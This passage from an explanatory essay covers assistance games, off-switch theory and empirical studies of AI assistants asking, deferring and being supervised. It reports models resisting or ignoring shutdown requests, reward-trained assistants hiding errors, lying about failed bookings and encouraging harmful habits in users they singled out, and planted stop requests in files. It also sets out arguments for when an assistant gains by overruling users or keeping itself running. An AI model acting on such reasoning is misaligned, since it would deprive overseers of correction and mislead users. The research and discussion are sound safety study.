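This was a deployment, but the system's users included its builders, who understood its rules and wanted it to work. There was also no comparison group without assistants. The project is good evidence that planning ahead can prevent certain failures, but weaker evidence that the assistants saved more time than they took up.

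The MDPs could not represent uncertainty about whether the user was in the office, so an assistant could take a silent keyboard to mean the office was empty when the user might be sitting there reading. A POMDP could have kept some probability on the user being there, but it would have been harder to solve.

Users also adapted to the assistants. Some preferred to arrive a minute or two early so that their assistant would not treat them as late and move the meeting. A later change in an assistant's behaviour could then disrupt these habits. The MDP had no term for this disruption, because it modelled where users were likely to go and when they might reply, but not how they would reorganise their day around the assistant.

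People also lost some privacy because the assistants posted their locations on a web page, but they had some control over what the assistants could do. Some users didn't let theirs move meetings to lunchtime, and users could insist on making a decision themselves when they knew they would be available to answer.

### When one person's help is another person's delay

When an assistant delays a meeting for a late user, much of the harm falls on the user's colleagues. Horvitz's rule accounts for that harm only if the designer includes it in the user's utilities. The MDPs in Electric Elves included colleagues' time, but the researchers decided how much it was worth.

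*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the assistance game to an assistant with several users. Each user has a reward function that the assistant doesn't know at the start. The assistant tries to maximise some combination of these rewards, such as their sum, while each user tries to maximise only their own. In an ordinary assistance game, the user has no reason to mislead the assistant because the two share a reward function, but when there are several users, one of them can get a higher reward by exaggerating their preferences a little.

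Suppose Ana and Ben share an office, and an assistant sets the temperature to the average of what they chose during a training period. Ana likes 20°C and Ben likes 24°C, so honest choices lead to 22°C. If Ben chooses 28°C instead, the average is 24°C, which is what he wants.

A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, shows that a widely used form of inverse reinforcement learning can be manipulated in the same way. A user who knows what the others did can quickly calculate which demonstration will pull the assistant towards their own ideal. Better design can't remove the problem altogether, because a theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that when there are more than two possible outcomes, any rule for combining people's choices either gives one person all the power or sometimes rewards dishonesty.

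The temptation to exaggerate shrinks if people have to live with what they demonstrate. Suppose Ben must sit in the heat during training, his discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 24°C, and he cares equally about the training period and what follows. His best choice is to demonstrate 24.8°C, and the assistant settles on 22.4°C. Fickinger and colleagues prove that honesty becomes the best choice if users' own actions matter enough to them compared with the assistant's. The proof requires that even the smallest lie make the user's own actions worse for them by some minimum amount. Ben never becomes completely honest because he can exaggerate by a fraction of a degree with almost no added discomfort.

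An assistant can also struggle to serve several users at once, even if they are all honest. Suppose two people prefer to meet on Monday and one prefers Tuesday. Monday is best if all three have equally mild preferences, but Tuesday is best if the first two barely care and the third would have to miss a Monday meeting. The assistant sees each person make the same choice in both cases. An assistant that watches first and then acts can avoid regret entirely with one user who always picks their favourite option, but Fickinger and colleagues prove that with several such users its regret can grow for as long as the game lasts.

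Their real-life example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from what people wrote to it. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The pranksters lost nothing by sending extreme messages, whereas the users of Electric Elves had to attend the meetings that their assistants moved. Both this and the fact that they worked together may have given those users less reason to game the system.

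### Did chatbots ask?

Early chatbots based on large language models seldom asked users what they meant when a request was unclear. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) compared these chatbots with people, using conversation logs from several sources. The chatbots were a third as likely as people to initiate clarification and a sixteenth as likely to make a follow-up request. Misunderstandings early in a conversation also predicted later breakdowns.

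Zhang, Knox and Choi suggested a cause in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024). Developers usually trained chatbots on people's ratings of single replies. A rater who sees only one reply can see that a question delays the answer, but not how much it would improve the answer. In Horvitz's terms, such ratings understate the value of asking. If they lower its values in the earlier example to 0.4 and −0.4, an assistant trained on them should never ask, however uncertain it is.

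In one study, researchers rated each clarifying question by simulating the rest of the conversation for each possible meaning of the request and judging the answers the question led to. This improved a standard measure of accuracy by 5% on ambiguous factual questions, and made the model slightly better at judging when it didn't need to ask.

Wu, Galley and colleagues used a similar idea in *CollabLLM* (2025), training a model on the simulated long-term effects of its replies. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%. The training rewarded collaboration in general, so the gains don't measure the value of questions alone. But they suggest that models' reluctance to ask came partly from how developers trained them. By 2026, all five models in Saracay and colleagues' shopping study asked questions.

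### Programming assistants that speak up

A programming assistant that offers help unprompted faces much the same decision as LookOut. Pu, Lazaro and colleagues tested one with 18 programmers in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025). Each programmer used three versions: one that waited for requests, one that also started conversations itself, and one that started conversations and also showed where it was working and what it was responding to. People worked more efficiently when the assistant took the initiative, but it also disrupted their work. Showing its activity reduced the disruption.

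Chen, Zhu and colleagues also found significant benefits from unprompted suggestions in a randomised experiment, *Need Help?* (2025), but the benefits depended on the design. In both studies, the researchers set the tasks. A programmer absorbed in their own problem may lose more from an interruption, and Horvitz's rule would then require the assistant to be surer before speaking.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

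The largest body of evidence from ordinary use comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how often the assistant stopped to ask for clarification and how often the user interrupted it across about 500,000 sessions.

User interruptions and questions from the assistant both became more common as tasks became more complex, but the questions increased faster. The assistant asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. This is what one would expect from an assistant that asks when it is uncertain.

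The reasons for stopping fit the prediction less neatly. Anthropic's categories cover both questions and other pauses:

| Why the assistant stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The assistant was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
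| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the 13% for unclear requests, and perhaps the 35% for choices between approaches, correspond closely to uncertainty about what the user wants. A missing password is an obstacle even when the goal is clear. Users most often interrupted to provide context or corrections. Some of those interruptions probably happened because the assistant should have asked but didn't detect that it was missing something.

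The increase in questions may have other explanations. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, so the assistant may have learned to ask in response to certain kinds of request, without comparing possible goals or weighing how much an interruption would disrupt the user. Product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may also produce questions, and a complex task may contain more points at which to stop. A stronger test would keep the task the same, vary how unclear the request is or how disruptive it is to interrupt the user, and check whether the assistant's questions change as the thresholds predict.

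Anthropic was studying its own product and has an interest in showing that Claude asks for guidance when appropriate. The researchers also used Claude to judge how complex each task was and why each session stopped, and privacy rules prevented them from reading the underlying conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The researchers counted questions but did not measure whether they led to better work.

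### How experienced users supervise

With practice, users let Claude Code act without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it carry out all its actions without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's message and the assistant's next stop), compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

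Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced ones let the assistant work and step in when something goes wrong. That would be sensible, because approving dozens of harmless actions takes attention that the user could spend watching for a serious mistake. The Decoder, a news site, emphasized how small the rise in interruptions was and concluded that experienced users didn't intervene much more often. The figures fit both descriptions, since the rate nearly doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

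These findings don't establish that practice caused the change. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Because the product asks for approval by default, some users may also have wanted fewer prompts from the start and only later found the setting that reduces them. Following the same users over time on comparable work would help separate these explanations.

On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to access its models, people seemed to be involved in 87% of the assistant's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. An assistant that applies Horvitz's rule to each step separately can end up asking a question at every one, just as the early Electric Elves could delay a meeting five minutes at a time. An assistant on a long task has to plan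 its questions together, because the tenth interruption may bother the user more than the first.

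## Does uncertainty about its goal make an AI defer to people?

A user who can refuse an assistant's proposals gains little if the assistant goes ahead anyway. An assistant with a fixed goal has a reason to ignore a refusal, because it can't reach the goal once the user has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that, under certain assumptions, an assistant that is unsure what the user wants does better by leaving the off switch alone.

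### The off-switch game

The assistant is considering a single action, which is worth U to the user. The user knows U, but the assistant has only a belief about it. Both share the payoff, as in any assistance game. The assistant moves first and has three options:

1. It can act without consulting the user, which earns E[U], the average value of U under its belief.
2. It can switch itself off, which earns 0.
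3. It can propose the action and wait, and the user then either allows it or switches the assistant off.

A user who judges perfectly allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so deferring has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. Because max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, its average is at least as large as E[U], the value of acting, and 0, the value of stopping. Deferring to a perfect judge is therefore never worse than acting or stopping, and it is strictly better than both if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

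Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a user who judges perfectly has an expected value of 6, because the user allows the action only when it is good. The gain of 4 is the expected harm that the user prevents.

This gain depends entirely on the user's knowledge. If a random fault operated the switch and let the action through half the time, whether it was good or bad, waiting would earn 1 on average instead of 2, so the assistant should act. An assistant that already knows U gains nothing by waiting, even if the user judges perfectly, and loses by waiting if the user can make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a conventional machine, which takes its goal as given, has a reason to disable its switch unless the user is perfectly rational.

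Making the assistant as uncertain as possible isn't a good solution. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the user gained most when the assistant's uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made the assistant more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Now suppose the user approves good proposals with probability p and blocks bad ones with probability q. In the same example, deferring earns

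6p − 4(1 − q)

Compared with acting, deferring gains 4q − 6(1 − p), which is the harm the user prevents minus the benefit lost when the user blocks good proposals. If p and q are equal, deferring is better only when the user is right more than 60% of the time, which is also the assistant's confidence in the action. In general, when a good action helps as much as a bad one harms, an assistant that favours acting should defer only to a user whose accuracy is higher than its own confidence. For example, an assistant that is 95% sure should overrule a user who is right 90% of the time.

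Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more general formula for a user who makes more mistakes when less is at stake. If the assistant's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the user allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how fast that probability rises with U. C is the event that the user overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is what the assistant gains because the user's decisions depend on U, and it shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain of U. The second is what the assistant would lose if the user overruled it at random. The paper's example of when deferring is wrong is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

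In these results, the assistant starts with a belief about U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the assistant learns U from the user's choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The user sometimes picks the wrong one when the two are close. The paper proves that the assistant should defer to such a user only if it is uncertain about U, and even then it shouldn't defer if the user is too unreliable. If answering a question burdens the user, an assistant with no uncertainty shouldn't defer even to a perfectly rational user.

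Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users, each of whom made 30 noisy choices. An assistant that kept only its best estimate of the user's preferences never deferred, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty, even approximately, sometimes did. The simulation illustrates the theorem but isn't independent evidence for it, since the simulated assistants chose according to the theory. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of uncertainty, naming neural networks as an example. But a neural network can also learn to ask through training, as Claude has.

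### How well do people judge an agent's proposals?

The permission prompts in Claude Code resemble the off-switch game more closely than most features of deployed software do. The assistant proposes a command, and the user allows or rejects it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure isn't an error rate. The company paid for an experiment to estimate how often people catch a harmful command.

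A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers caught the command in 143 sessions (13.6%), and an automated check caught it in 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the check had allowed.

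These figures give a rough idea of how much deferring to a real person helps. If nearly all the commands behind the 97% figure were good ones, p is about 0.97, and the experiment suggests a q of 0.136. Deferring in the earlier example then yields about 2.36, so the gain over acting falls from 4 to 0.36. If the burden on the user of reading the prompt and deciding is greater than 0.36, the assistant should act without asking. The testers also became less careful, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 5%, the gain is 0.02, and almost any burden from asking cancels it.

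A 40% chance of harm is unrealistically high for a coding agent, but more realistic odds give a similar result. Suppose one command in a thousand is harmful, and a harmful command does a thousand times as much damage as a good command does good. With the same p and q, asking about every command gains about 0.11 of the value of a good command each time, or 0.02 late in a session. The gain is somewhat larger if a user who wrongly rejects a command can ask for it again.

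The testers may have been worse judges than ordinary users. They weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Each saw only one dangerous command. But ordinary users don't seem to value the prompts much either. About a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the assistant not to ask again about a type of command.

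Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. It also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so they may have differed in other ways, and a model judged how serious the harm was. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic engineering post, is more cautious. The version of the check it describes missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and the post warns that the check can't replace careful human review of important systems.

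The theorem recommends deferring to the user because the user knows U. The automated check, which judges in the user's place, has to infer what the user wants from the user's messages and the assistant's commands. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, which is the kind of mistake the off switch was supposed to correct. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite the project's history.

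Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan shows what the assistant is trying to achieve, which the user is well placed to judge, whereas a permission request may show a line of shell code that is hard to interpret. But users may also reject a plan just to change a detail, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

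This contrast raises a doubt about one proposed way of making users better judges, which is to have them approve each small step instead of a whole plan. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, argue that people are more likely to misjudge a long plan than a single step. But with step-by-step approval, longer tasks require more questions, and Freedman and Gleave point out that an assistant that asked before picking up every mug would be safe but practically useless. The Claude Code data suggest that it might not even be safe, because users pay less attention as the questions accumulate.

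### An assistant that has learned enough

Even when the person judges well, the AI's reason to defer may not last. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied an assistant that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it, using the orders to learn what the user wants. They proved that the best assistant obeys every order only if the user is perfectly rational. With any other user, it starts to disobey as it learns, and eventually follows only the orders that are best for the user.

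If the assistant has the right model, disobedience helps the user. Careless users eventually benefit the most because they give more bad orders, but the assistant takes longer to learn from them. If the model is wrong, the assistant may overrule good orders. Suppose it assumes that people choosing a route care only about time and price, and the user orders a slow, expensive route with a view of the sea. No weighting of time and price makes that route the best, so the assistant won't take it.

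Milli and colleagues found that an assistant whose model leaves out something the user cares about obeys too little, while one whose model includes irrelevant things obeys more. They recommend erring towards obedience by giving the assistant a richer model than it seems to need. They also found that an assistant using one simple method to estimate the user's preferences should follow nearly every first order. If it would often disobey first orders, its model is probably missing something.

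*Problem of fully updated deference* makes a stronger objection. Besides acting on its present guess or letting the user switch it off, the assistant can resist being switched off, learn what the user wants, and then act. If the assistant in the worked example could study the user until it was 99% accurate at telling good actions from bad, acting alone would earn 5.9. That is 0.1 less than it would earn by deferring to a perfect judge, but more than the 2.36 from deferring to a judge like the testers.

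Even before it finishes learning, an assistant has a reason to keep itself running if it can foresee that it will one day know enough to act alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem. In their game, the user's decision about the switch is the only source of information about U, and they warned that an assistant with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those, and then decide.

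Repeating the game creates a similar incentive. Freedman and Gleave give an example with 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. The assistant proposes the first action and the user tells it to switch off. The assistant learns that this action is bad, but it still has 99 rounds in which the other might be good. Its best policy is to stay on, do nothing this round and propose the second action in the next. Letting the user say "wait" as well as "switch off" solves this, because a user who still wants help will say "wait", so the assistant has no reason to ignore an order to switch off.

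Freedman and Gleave also note that the assistant in this example doesn't carry out the action the user rejected, so it avoids the immediate harm even though it fails a strict test of obedience to the off switch. They suggest that researchers ask how close to full deference an assistant has to be to prevent a catastrophe. An assistant that asks only when it is uncertain may be better than one that asks all the time, provided its uncertainty is accurate.

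### Can the assistant be wrong beyond correction?

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) prints an exchange about this objection between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Russell replied that an assistant can become certain of something badly wrong only if its designers gave the truth a probability of zero at the start. He argued that an assistant that is still uncertain will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If it ends up with a very slightly wrong goal, he added, the user would probably still do far better than without its help.

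Yudkowsky answered that the assistant would stop deferring once it expected that further evidence wouldn't be worth collecting, even if it was still uncertain. He also doubted that the remaining error would be slight. He thought that any rule people now know how to write for learning human values would lead to a result far from those values, and that an assistant pursuing that result would not let anyone correct the rule.

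According to the post, the main disagreement is over whether the assistant could end up with a wrong model of the user that nobody can correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's argument works; otherwise, Russell's does. Neither could point to a test on a system with broad goals. In small experiments, such as Bobu and colleagues' work with coffee cups, assistants have become confident in the wrong goal when the right one was missing from their list of possible goals. These results support Yudkowsky's view that such errors can happen, but not his claim that they would be disastrous.

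*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a small programming error can have this effect. In its example, a user's preference θ is either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In one case in ten, a programmer gets a sign wrong, so the assistant calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

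The faulty assistant values the risky action at either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it always takes it. The user can order it to do something else, or even to shut down, but it treats these orders only as evidence about θ. Nothing the user says can convince it that the formula is wrong, because it gives that zero probability. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.9, so the user would be better off without the assistant.

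If the programmers instead build in a rule that the assistant must shut down when told, the user can order the safe action and press the switch if the assistant disobeys. This earns 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. Carey argues that it is more realistic to check one small piece of code than to get every belief and every part of the reward function right. But the built-in rule fails if the assistant can avoid the situations in which the switch works. If the assistant is instead rewarded for shutting down, a large enough reward makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the assistant would otherwise have earned, it will avoid the switch for even a tiny advantage.

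More recent proposals give the switch strict priority over the task. In Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, no amount of success at the task can make up for ignoring an instruction to shut down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the assistant five separate goals in order of priority, with deference near the top and the task at the bottom. The paper proves a limit on the probability of a safety violation even if the assistant has learned each goal imperfectly. Such an assistant doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal to defer. But these designs lack the main attraction of the off-switch game, in which the assistant defers because that is the best way to help.

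### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the user knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a perfectly rational user may do better with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. The computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the user knows which. The assistant has some code that does the job on one version but not the other, and only the assistant knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

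| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it is proposing. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs the code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for version 2.0, the user can infer from a question which code the assistant has, and agrees only when that code will work. The average payoff rises to 1.75.

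The assistant bypasses the user half the time, and the user is better off for it. If the assistant could instead tell the user which code it has, the user could make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without any loss. The same is true if the user already knows everything the assistant knows. An assistant that knows everything the user knows never needs to defer.

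Between these extremes, sensible-looking improvements can reduce deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a user who knows only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always asks. If the user learns the full number, the best assistant asks about only one of two types of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33. Letting the assistant send a few more messages can also make it defer less. These examples show that how often an assistant asks is a poor measure of how well it serves the user, but they depend on carefully chosen payoffs and don't show how often the same thing happens with real software.

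Permission prompts raise the same problem. The user knows what the project is for, but the assistant may know better what a command will do. If the prompt shows only the command, the user may not have enough information to decide whether to approve it.

### Do language models stop when told to?

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models accept being shut down. In one of the best-known experiments, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. It also argues that most of the other results are evidence against widespread resistance, and points out that neither stopping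 nor continuing would have caused harm.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much broader test on seven newer models. It inserted a request to stop at various points in recordings of agents working on programming tasks, then recorded what each model did next. The model could use a digital signature to check whether the request came from the authorised operator. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to stop 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench programming problems, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench command-line tasks, and 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7%.

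The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another in which they planted requests to stop inside files and data that the model read while working. The table shows the results for command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
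| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, most of the models that didn't stop continued the task without comment, so a low rate of open refusal would be misleading. The scoring also makes the models look slightly worse than they were. In the developer conversations, 18.5% of the responses counted as failures came from models that had agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

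These results neither confirm nor refute the theorem, because developers didn't build these models to act on a belief about the user's payoff. The results do show that a system can stop nearly every time it is told to, even if no one designed it to be uncertain about that payoff. Training it to follow instructions may be enough in ordinary cases.

Some of the results still look like what the theory predicts. In the off-switch game, stopping is worthwhile because the user's decision carries information about U. A message from an unknown source carries less, and six of the seven models were less likely to stop on command-line tasks when they couldn't check who had sent it. The wording of the request also mattered. Models in the main test were most likely to comply when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task, which makes clear that nobody wants the result. On SWE-bench, they were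 least likely to comply with a warning that they had nearly used up their budget, which doesn't make clear whether anyone still wants the work. Kimi took this warning as a reason to finish the repair quickly.

Other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the developer conversations, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. An assistant that was uncertain about the user's wishes should treat a verified order to stop as strong evidence of what the user wants. Some of these models' stated reasons were that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. But a model's stated reason may not be its real one, and Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons into categories. According to Benavoli and colleagues, Schlatter and colleagues also found that most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction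 to allow it came from the developer's system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it came from the user.

A more direct test would use the same request to stop each time and vary how clearly the task describes what the user wants. If uncertainty about the goal causes deference, models should stop more readily when the goal is vague. They should also stop less readily as they learn more about the user, and even less readily if they have seen that user make mistakes.

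The planted requests also matter for the proposals to give shutdown strict priority. Gemini stopped for 26 of the 32, and Qwen, which was the worst at obeying genuine requests, stopped for none. If an assistant obeys every message telling it to stop, anyone who can edit a file it reads can switch it off. Carey's small, verified piece of code would therefore have to check who sent the order as well as ensure that the assistant obeys it.

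## Did the models foresee assistants that flatter and mislead?

When a user approves a command without understanding it, the command runs, and the approval may also become training data. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. But people can rate only what they see, and an assistant that searches the web or runs commands does much of its work out of sight.

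*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) predicts that an assistant learning under these conditions will gain by making its results look better than they are, and sometimes by working to look good at the expense of the task.

### The value the user believes they got

In their model, the assistant sees everything that happens and the user sees only part of it, such as a log file. The user forms a belief about what happened and makes a Boltzmann-rational choice between outputs on that basis. If s is the full sequence of events, o is the part the user sees and G(s) is the true value of s, the user's estimate of that value is

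G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′|o)·G(s′)

B(s′|o) is the probability the user assigns to each sequence s′ that could have produced o. Standard RLHF assumes that users see everything, so it treats G_obs as G. Even with unlimited comparisons, it favours the policy with the highest average G_obs.

A policy's apparent average value J_obs is related to its true average value J by

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the user overestimates results and E⁻ the average amount by which the user underestimates them. Suppose RLHF picks a policy that looks better than the best one but is really worse. Switching from the best policy to this one raises J_obs and lowers J, so E⁺ must rise, E⁻ must fall, or both. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for a policy that looks better because E⁺ has risen, and "overjustification" for one that lowers E⁻ at the expense of true value.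 Neither requires the assistant to intend anything.

Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets a supervisor for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest planning. If the student instead goes through the work in detail for the whole hour, the supervisor gets a more accurate picture of it, but there is no time left to decide what to do next.

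### A hidden error message

One of their examples shows both problems. An assistant has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user, and can try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and a visible failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also add a command that hides any error message, in which case a failure subtracts 6. The log shows a successful installation with or without that command. If the log shows only the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed, and hidden the error.

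Suppose the installation works half the time, and a user who sees only the driver in the log considers both explanations equally likely. This user values such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. An assistant that shows its errors averages 3.5 (11 or −4). One that hides them averages 3 (11 or −5) but appears to average 4.5 (11 or −2). RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors.

Suppose the installation works only one time in ten, and the user is 90% sure that a log showing only the driver hides a failure. The assistant should stop after the driver, but stopping will look terrible to this user.

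| After installing the driver | Even odds, trusting user: true value | Apparent value | Long odds, suspicious user: true value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

With the suspicious user, RLHF favors an attempt that will probably fail, because attempting the task shows that the assistant isn't hiding anything. Once the user's suspicion exceeds five in six, the assistant no longer gains by hiding errors, but a sensible decision to stop also looks like a cover-up.

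A user who knew the assistant's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would not be fooled, but Lang and colleagues consider such a user unrealistic. They also tried giving the learning algorithm information about what the user could see and believed. With simulated users, this led to the best policy in three of four cases, one of them by luck. It didn't help with the trusting user above, because a successful installation looks the same with or without the command that hides errors, so the user's choices can't show how much they object to that command.

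### Evaluators after feedback training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether feedback training makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to solve programming problems. Then 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more money for correct judgments.

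| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's ratings of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. The question-answering model had invented evidence before training too, but afterwards the invented evidence was more persuasive. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

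Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the output was actually correct. Those models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

These experiments match the theory less closely than they appear to. The evaluators had the whole passage and could run the programs, so they were limited more by time than by access to information. Lang's model can treat an unread paragraph as something the user hasn't seen, but it doesn't predict which paragraphs a hurried reader will skip. The programming model also wasn't trained on human ratings. The researchers had noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest.

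There is less evidence of overjustification. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on votes from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange wrote longer and worse replies. This would be overjustification if the extra length helped readers see that the work was sound, but people may simply vote for long answers.

### Learning whom to mislead

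*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment much closer to the hidden error message. A simulated user asks for a booking, the booking tool fails, and the user sees only what the assistant writes. Admitting the failure usually earns a bad rating. A small open model from Meta learned to report that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of booking with questions such as whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but steered users away from booking instead.

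In another test, users discussed harmful habits with an assistant acting as a therapist. Only 2% of them gave good ratings when it encouraged those habits. The assistant learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them) and toxicity were no worse than before training.

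The researchers had designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the result shows only that training will teach a model to behave badly if users reward it. It is unknown how many real users do, although the second test suggests that a few are enough.

### The GPT-4o update

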